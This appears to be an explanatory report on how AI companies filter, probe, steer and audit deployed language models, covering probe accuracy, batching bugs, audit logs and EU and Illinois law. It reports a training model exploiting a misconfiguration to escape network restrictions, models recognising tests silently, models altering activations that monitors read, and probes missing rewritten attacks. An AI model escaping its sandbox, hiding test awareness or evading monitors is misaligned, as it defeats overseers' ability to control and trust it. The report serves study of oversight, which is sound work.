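Suppose a harmful exchange has smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 3, and the harm appears only at the end. The cross-entropy loss is 3.05 at each of the first two positions and 0.05 at the last. Training on an ordinary average of these losses, 2.05, would push the probe to raise the alarm during the harmless opening. The weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995, so the weighted loss is 0.06. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the highest score. This suits a system in which a single alarm can end a reply.

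### What protects current frontier models

Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, still describe false refusals as a problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the company has temporarily widened its safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works on its classifiers' false-positive rate. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, triggers about 55% fewer blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through.

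Anthropic also sells the model behind Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2, with more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mythos is available to organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes and to Claude Enterprise customers through Claude Security, according to TecAdmin. Because much of the restriction is outside the weights, Anthropic can apply different policies to different customers without training a second model.

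OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, also released in November, meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, according to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Updating a model can therefore weaken its refusals, which is a reason to keep separate filters.

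OpenAI usually combines several safeguards, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which other developers could use to train their own models. The average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Between the two tests, OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards, which include training, classifiers and restrictions on the API (the interface through which customers' software uses the model).

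Controls on what a model can access also fail. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to get past OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes layers of alignment training, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that these layers include a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the shared serving infrastructure, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism.

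Google uses probes to detect cybersecurity misuse in public versions of Gemini, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

### Weights, updates and batches

The weights of Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and the Gemini 4 models are not public, so customers, who can only use these models through APIs, can't install probes or steering vectors themselves. They can still add instructions, filter text, restrict tools and keep logs. The table compares what different controls require from an operator who has the weights.

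| | Text and tool controls | Probe | Steering with an SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to activations | None | Read | Read and change |
| Work for each model | Test and adjust | Collect labelled examples and fit a probe | Obtain an SAE for the layer, choose a latent and a strength, measure side effects |
| After a model update | Test again | Usually refit | Repeat most of the work |

Steering with a contrast vector doesn't require an SAE, but Ong and colleagues' method for measuring side effects still needs nearly 2,000 test responses per vector. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, so an operator who adopts every release would have to repeat these tests often. Text filters also need maintenance, because attackers learn to evade them and models start to write differently. But a text filter can still run on a new model's replies,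 while a direction from the old model's activations may be meaningless in the new one.

Changing activations can also interfere with the methods that make serving affordable. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and when one finishes, a new request takes its row. Suppose requests A, B and C occupy rows 1, 2 and 3, and the operator is steering only B. When B finishes, request D takes row 2. If the software stored the instruction as "steer row 2", it will steer D by mistake.

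Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured the effect of mishandling stored state. Their system reads activations, applies an operator's rules and decides whether to release each reply. When they stored its state by row instead of by request and stopped clearing it for new requests, 904 of 1,704 decisions changed. The system released 878 replies to harmful prompts that it had refused before these changes. The detectors and rules were the same in both cases.

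Steering can also slow down a server. Research code often edits activations with a Python hook, a small function that runs at a chosen layer. Fast servers replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations without running Python, so using a hook means switching this off. In vLLM, a popular open-source serving engine, a hook that read activations without changing them cut throughput to 35–49% of normal. Zhang and colleagues built the reading into the recorded sequence and kept at least 96%. Adding a vector there should also be fast, since it takes only one addition per entry of the activation. The slowdown therefore comes from common research tools rather than steering itself, but someone has to do the engineering for each serving engine.

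Steering also makes the key–value cache less efficient. Requests that begin with the same system prompt can normally share the cached keys and values for that text. Requests steered during the prompt can't share this cache with unsteered requests, and each combination of steering vector and strength needs its own. Probes don't have this problem because they leave the activations unchanged.

### Probes that leave the decision to other software

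A probe still requires access to the weights and must be fitted to the particular model, but a mistaken reading can't distort the reply. The software can respond to a reading by refusing the request, running a slower classifier or logging it. This makes probes a useful compromise for a company that serves its own model.

Long inputs are the main difficulty Kramár and colleagues describe. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The simplest probe averages the scores of all tokens, which hides a short harmful passage in a long document. If 100 tokens score +5 and 99,900 score −1, the average is −0.99. Taking the highest score avoids this, but each additional token increases the chance of a false alarm.

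The team's chosen probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the team prompted to classify the same inputs.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Attacks in rewritten prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average score | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
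| Probe, highest scores | 0% | 3.9% | 44.0% |
| Chosen probe | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The chosen probe's overall error was 2.64%, close to Flash's 2.04%, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But this error is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so it can be low even when the probe misses many attacks. The probe missed more than 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten as natural-sounding stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

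Using Flash only when the probe's output was uncertain cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. It also gave a lower error, but the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues' system goes further in separating reading from deciding. Interchangeable detectors read the model's activations, and an operator's rules determine how the system responds. The software also records whether every required check ran. If one didn't, the user gets a fixed refusal, so a technical failure isn't treated as permission. Rules can refuse a request or stop a reply but can't override one another, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter.

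The main test used linear probes on Qwen3-4B, with a single check after 64 generated tokens. The share of HarmBench's harmful requests that produced a harmful reply fell from 39.4% to 3.3%. False refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 0.8% to 3.1%. The size of the improvement depends on the judge. HarmBench's own classifier rated 50.1% of replies harmful without the policy and 8.4% with it.

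The team also compared the probes with Llama Guard 3, a text classifier run on the finished replies. Llama Guard had been the judge in the main test, so the team used a different model as the judge for this comparison.

| Defence | Harmful replies released, HarmBench | False refusals, XSTest | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Probes | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

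The probes let through about half as many harmful replies but refused nearly three times as many harmless requests. An operator could reverse that ranking by moving the thresholds, so the test doesn't show that reading activations is better than reading text. But adding the probes to Llama Guard blocked most of the harmful replies that Llama Guard alone let through, which suggests that the two make different mistakes, as Anthropic also found.

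The same system can use SAE latents as detectors, with mixed results. On Gemma 3 4B, a rule based on a few latents reduced harmful replies about chemical and biological weapons from 46.3% to 25.9%. Rules for cybercrime and misinformation each triggered on 9% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Latents did better at detecting requests for the text of books and songs, catching at least 92% of them. The server computes only the latents the rules use, 15 out of 262,144, so even a very large SAE adds little computation.

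These tests don't closely match a frontier deployment. They cover only single-turn requests, and no attacker adapted to the probes. The system holds each reply until it is complete, so users can't read it as the model writes. It also can't yet split a model across several GPUs, which the largest models require. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) that models also have some ability to alter the activations that monitors read.

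### What steering can still offer

Steering adds no text to the prompt, so users have no extra instruction to extract or argue with, and they have more of the context for their own material. It usually saves little money. At TecAdmin's listed prices for Fable 5.2, adding a 500-token instruction to a million requests costs $4,000, or about $100 if the server reads it from a cache.

A more distinctive advantage of steering is that operators can adjust its strength by degrees. They can raise the steering coefficient α by 10%, although the effect won't necessarily grow in proportion. They have no reliable way to make the instruction "be slightly more cautious" 10% stronger. Adjusting a filter's threshold changes how many replies it blocks, but can't make a reply a little warmer or less flattering.

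Steering may also achieve effects that instructions can't. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. Telling a model that it isn't in a test may only make it more suspicious, but developers can use steering to try to weaken the recognition directly. Kowalski and colleagues cite frontier labs that use steering for this purpose. Steering is well suited to pre-release testing because the lab has the weights, uses a limited set of prompts and can discard the steered model's outputs. A side effect that would be unacceptable in a product may be tolerable in testing if it doesn't distort the results.

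Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Leong steered seven open models along directions that represent where a piece of text came from. In 1,895 trials, this never changed whether the model mentioned the delete tool. Leong could read the text's source from the activations with at least 97.5% accuracy, but much of that signal probably came from formatting.

Conditional steering could also work alongside outside checks, as an alternative to refusing outright. Zhang and colleagues suggest this extension of their system but warn that steering could hide the evidence another rule depends on. If a rule refuses requests when the reading for "weapons" exceeds 5, and steering lowers that reading from 8 to 3, the rule won't trigger even if the reply is still harmful. The software would have to take the reading before steering, and an output filter should still check the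 text.

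## Which controls can be audited?

An auditor can check a control that blocks or releases a reply more easily than one that changes how the model writes it. Text filters and probes are therefore easier to audit than steering, even though probes, like steering, need access to the model's activations. With any of these controls, an auditor who sees only the outputs often can't tell which part of the system produced them.

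### Five questions about one reply

Suppose a bank runs an assistant on an open model. The assistant may explain financial products but must not give investment advice. A customer asks, "Should I put my savings in your technology fund?", and the assistant declines to advise. Months later, an auditor wants to know whether the bank's control worked as claimed, and asks five questions:

1. Do the records identify the exact rule in force at the time?
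2. Do they show that the rule ran on this request?
3. Do they show what the rule changed?
4. Can the auditor reproduce the decision?
5. Is the rule's stated meaning true? That is, does it act on investment advice, and only on that?

The bank could enforce its ban in any of these ways:

- A *text filter*, here a trained classifier, scores each draft reply for investment advice, and the software blocks the reply if the score is above 0.8.
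- A *steering vector* pushes every activation after layer 20 by 6 units away from an "investment advice" direction.
- A *clamped latent* holds an SAE latent labelled "investment recommendations" at zero.
- A *probe* scores the activations after layer 20, and the software blocks the reply if the score is above 0.8.

The table assumes that the bank keeps full records.

| | Text filter | Steering vector | Clamped latent | Probe with threshold |
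|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule identified? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ran on this request? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change recorded? | Yes | In the activations, but not in the reply | In the activations, but not in the reply | Yes |
| Decision reproducible? | Yes, from the stored text | The edit, but perhaps not the reply | The edit, but perhaps not the reply | Yes, with the weights, except close to the threshold |
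| Meaning true? | Not entirely, but the auditor can count the errors | Unknown without broad tests | Unknown without broad tests, and the label may be wrong | Not entirely, but the auditor can count the errors |

The bank can answer the first two questions mostly through good record-keeping. It can identify any of these rules by its *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The bank can show that the rule ran only if the software logs it by request, not by batch row.

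The controls differ on the third question. The filter and the probe act on a draft reply, so the bank can store both the draft and the refusal that replaced it. With steering, there is no unsteered draft to store. The auditor can generate unsteered replies later, but models usually pick tokens partly at random, so two replies can differ even without steering. If 6 of 20 unsteered replies contain advice and only 1 of 20 steered replies does, steering probably reduces advice on this prompt, but the auditor still can't tell what this customer would have received without it.

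A better test is for the auditor to run the stored reply through the model with steering on and then off, and compare the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. If the natural logarithm of the whole reply's probability is −5 with steering and −9 without, steering made that reply about 55 times (e⁴) as likely. The test requires the original weights and the full conversation, including a record of which earlier tokens the software steered.

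A clamped latent needs a more detailed log, with the latent's strength before each edit, because the rule may have run without changing anything.

To reproduce a filter's decision, the auditor runs the same classifier on the stored text. For the probe, they must also run the language model to recalculate its activations. Storing a vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token would take about 8 kilobytes per token. A 1,000-token conversation would then need 8 megabytes, while its text fills only a few kilobytes. Recalculated activations can also differ slightly, because the rounding depends on which other requests were in the batch. The difference could move a score of 0.8001 below a threshold of 0.8, though it hardly matters for a score of 0.95. In steered generation, a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

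### Readable rules, opaque classifiers

The usual argument for proxy-level controls is that ordinary staff can audit them. A compliance officer who knows nothing about activations can read a rule such as "do not give investment advice", compare this month's policy with last month's line by line, and look through the blocked replies.

The argument is strongest for fixed rules. When software like Leong's permission checker rejects a tool call because the file is outside the permitted directory, an auditor can find the reason in the code, and the answer to all five questions can be yes.

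A trained text classifier is hard to audit. Suppose one meant to block financial advice blocks "Our technology fund charges 0.4% a year", which is a statement of fact. The log contains the text, the classifier's version and a score of 0.91, but no reason for the score. An auditor can delete the percentage or replace "fund" with "account" and see whether the score falls, but each test explains only that one reply. Anyone can read Anthropic's constitution for its classifiers, but a written policy doesn't explain individual scores, which are computed from the trained weights.

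The auditor can still measure how often the filter is wrong. Suppose people label 1,000 stored drafts and find that 200 contain advice the filter should block. If the filter blocked 180 of those and 40 of the 800 harmless drafts, it misses 10% of the advice and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless drafts. A filter or a probe with a threshold can fail in only these two ways. Steering can also make the assistant ruder, less accurate or more willing to help with fraud, so the auditor has to test for each of these side effects. Existing forecasts of side effects are too inaccurate to replace those tests.

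Some controls outside the model lack the filter's advantage. If the bank adds "do not give investment advice" to the prompt, anyone can read the rule, but it influences the reply as the model writes it. The bank has no draft written without the instruction, so the auditor has the same difficulty with the third question as with steering.

### Logs of internal edits

Internal interventions are more exact than instructions. "Be careful about investments" could mean many things, whereas a vector, a layer and a coefficient specify every number that the software adds. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, built a steering method around this advantage. For each token that Gemma 2 2B generates, the method

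1. passes the residual-stream activation at one layer to a small *policy network*;
2. lets the policy network choose one of about 16,000 SAE latents;
3. adds that latent's decoder direction, multiplied by a fixed coefficient, to the activation;
4. logs the choice.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy network by rewarding it when the final answer is correct or, on harmful requests, when the language model refuses. After training, the policy network always picks its highest-scoring latent and the language model always picks its most likely token, which makes runs easier to reproduce. The whole procedure adds 8–9% to response time.

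The bank's log would contain one entry per token, so an auditor could find the exact token at which steering began to change the reply, repeat the run with a different latent there, and compare the results. The effect of a single steering vector applied everywhere can't be divided up in a comparable way.

The steering itself achieved less. Refusals on HarmBench rose from 41% to 49%, but the unsteered figure varied by about 9 points between runs, and amplifying the most active latent gave 48%. On MMLU, restricting the unsteered model to the four permitted answers raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%, and the trained policy reached only 55.6%. Steering several layers at once raised HarmBench refusals to 87%, but then no single latent accounts for the edit to a token. Cho and colleagues therefore kept the weaker, single-layer version as their main method, and an operator would face the same trade-off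 between strong control and a simple log.

Interpreting the log's entries is the larger problem. The log identifies latent 347 exactly, but an auditor relies on its label, "phrases and concepts related to accountability and compliance", to know what it represents. The table lists some of the latents that the policy used on school mathematics problems, with the number of answers that changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, when the edits included each latent.

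| Label of the latent | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of the word "vice" | 11 | 4 |
| Accountability and compliance | 15 | 7 |
| Mathematical operations and expressions | 19 | 9 |
| Mathematical expressions or equations | 1 | 10 |
| Mathematical notation, circles and angles | 7 | 16 |

An auditor reading these labels would probably approve the last latent for mathematics and question the first. The counts don't isolate each latent's effect, since one answer can involve edits with many latents, but a closer comparison gave similar results. On a problem about speed, a latent labelled "emotional relationships" led to the correct multiplication, and one labelled "claims and benefits", from a later layer, led to a wrong division. Cho and colleagues concluded that labels are of limited use for predicting steering's effects, although elsewhere they describe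 the successful edits as semantically coherent.

The log also does not show why the policy network chose a latent. Like the text classifier, the policy network is a trained network, and an auditor can record its output without understanding how it was produced. And if the bank clamps its "investment recommendations" latent but another latent has absorbed part of the concept, the assistant may still give investment advice even though the log is accurate.

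### Which part of the system caused the behaviour?

Suppose customers notice the assistant recommending the bank's own funds more often than it did last month. Someone may have changed the model's weights or hidden instructions, or added steering. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, calls the difficulty of telling these apart the *inference attribution problem* and proves a simple version of it.

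Write P(w) for the probability that a model gives to the next word w, and Q(w) for the probability that the bank wants. Software can turn P into Q by adding

s(w) = ln(Q(w) ÷ P(w))

to the model's logit for each word, provided that P isn't zero for any word that Q allows. In the example, model A favours bonds, and the software adjusts its logits to favour cash. Model B favours cash without any adjustment.

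| Next word | Model A alone | Added to the logit | Model A as served | Model B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bonds | 0.5 | −0.92 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| shares | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| cash | 0.2 | +0.92 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both systems give customers the same distribution, so no number of test questions can distinguish them. Camargo's proof covers changes to the logits, and he extends the conclusion informally to prompts and activation steering. Constant steering is equivalent to a change to the weights, because adding αv to every token's activation after layer 20 gives the same result as building αv into layer 20 as a permanent bias.

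Camargo distinguishes detecting a change from attributing it to a cause. An auditor could repeatedly ask the assistant to compare fund A with fund B, then B with A. A consistent preference for the bank's fund would be good evidence that the deployed system is biased, whatever the cause. That may be all that matters to the bank's customers, but the cause also matters to whoever has to fix the bias and to a regulator deciding whether the bank or its model supplier is responsible.

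The paper is conceptual and presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models in this way. The proof also assumes that the auditor sees only the model's outputs. Open weights, token probabilities or a reference copy of the model can narrow down the cause.

Camargo proposes a signed record of the whole configuration: hashes of the weights, the steering and filtering policies, the sampling settings and the serving code, with the time. Secure hardware would confirm that this configuration actually ran, and a tamper-evident log would record every change to it. This would answer the first audit question for both internal and external controls, and would also reveal when a provider had changed a model's behaviour without changing its name. But a hash can't establish that a rule is fair or that its label is accurate, so a mislabelled steering vector would pass every check.

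### What auditors can learn from inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box* access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and activations and fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers documentation, code, training data and deployment details.

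One of Casper and colleagues' objections to black-box audits applies to proxy-level controls. An auditor who sees only replies can't test an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. When the bank's assistant refuses, the auditor doesn't know whether the filter blocked a draft or the model itself declined, and so can't tell what would happen if the filter failed. The bank's text filter is therefore easy to audit only for someone with the bank's logs. Casper and colleagues also warn that developers who know the test questions can fix the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

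*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It argues mainly that black-box tests examine the system people actually use, whatever its inner workings, and so provide concrete evidence of how it behaves. This is an advantage over inspecting a steering vector, which may not do what its label suggests. Defending this minimum is compatible with the other paper's argument that it isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

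However, a test is a reliable guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that Claude often recognises tests without mentioning it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation in text, whereas an SAE gives a list of latents. One copy of the model writes the explanation, another reconstructs the activation from that text alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an evaluation of destructive coding behaviour, the explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never said so in its replies. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations.

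Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model represents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support for them. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common. Even if the figures are right, they don't prove that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour.

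NLAs have also helped researchers trace a model's behavior to its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one case the question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The NLA explanations suggested that the model's processing centered on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. They could not have established this cause from the model's replies alone.

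In a more controlled test, AI agents had to discover the hidden motive of a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave for this purpose. Without the training data that produced the motive, they succeeded less than 3% of the time with tools other than NLAs, such as SAEs, and still only 12–15% of the time with NLAs.

NLA explanations can also be false. They sometimes include details that aren't in the conversation, and a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch than a false quotation. As with SAEs, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them by other methods. Anthropic considers it impractical to run NLAs on every token of a long transcript, because explaining each activation takes hundreds of tokens. NLAs are better suited to investigating a few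 suspicious replies than to logging every one.

### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but a bank's assistant that only explains products may not count as high-risk.

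Illinois requires audits as well as records, but only from the largest developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law goes further than those in California and New York by requiring an annual independent audit. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies this requirement from 2028 to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't apply to the bank's rule on investment advice.

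Under the bill, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site. The bill doesn't specifically mention weights or activations. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own published safety framework. A developer could pass by doing what its framework describes, even if an individual filter or steering vector works poorly.

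Neither law requires a particular type of control. The Illinois bill calls for "mitigations" without naming any, and Article 12 is about recording events, whichever control produces them.
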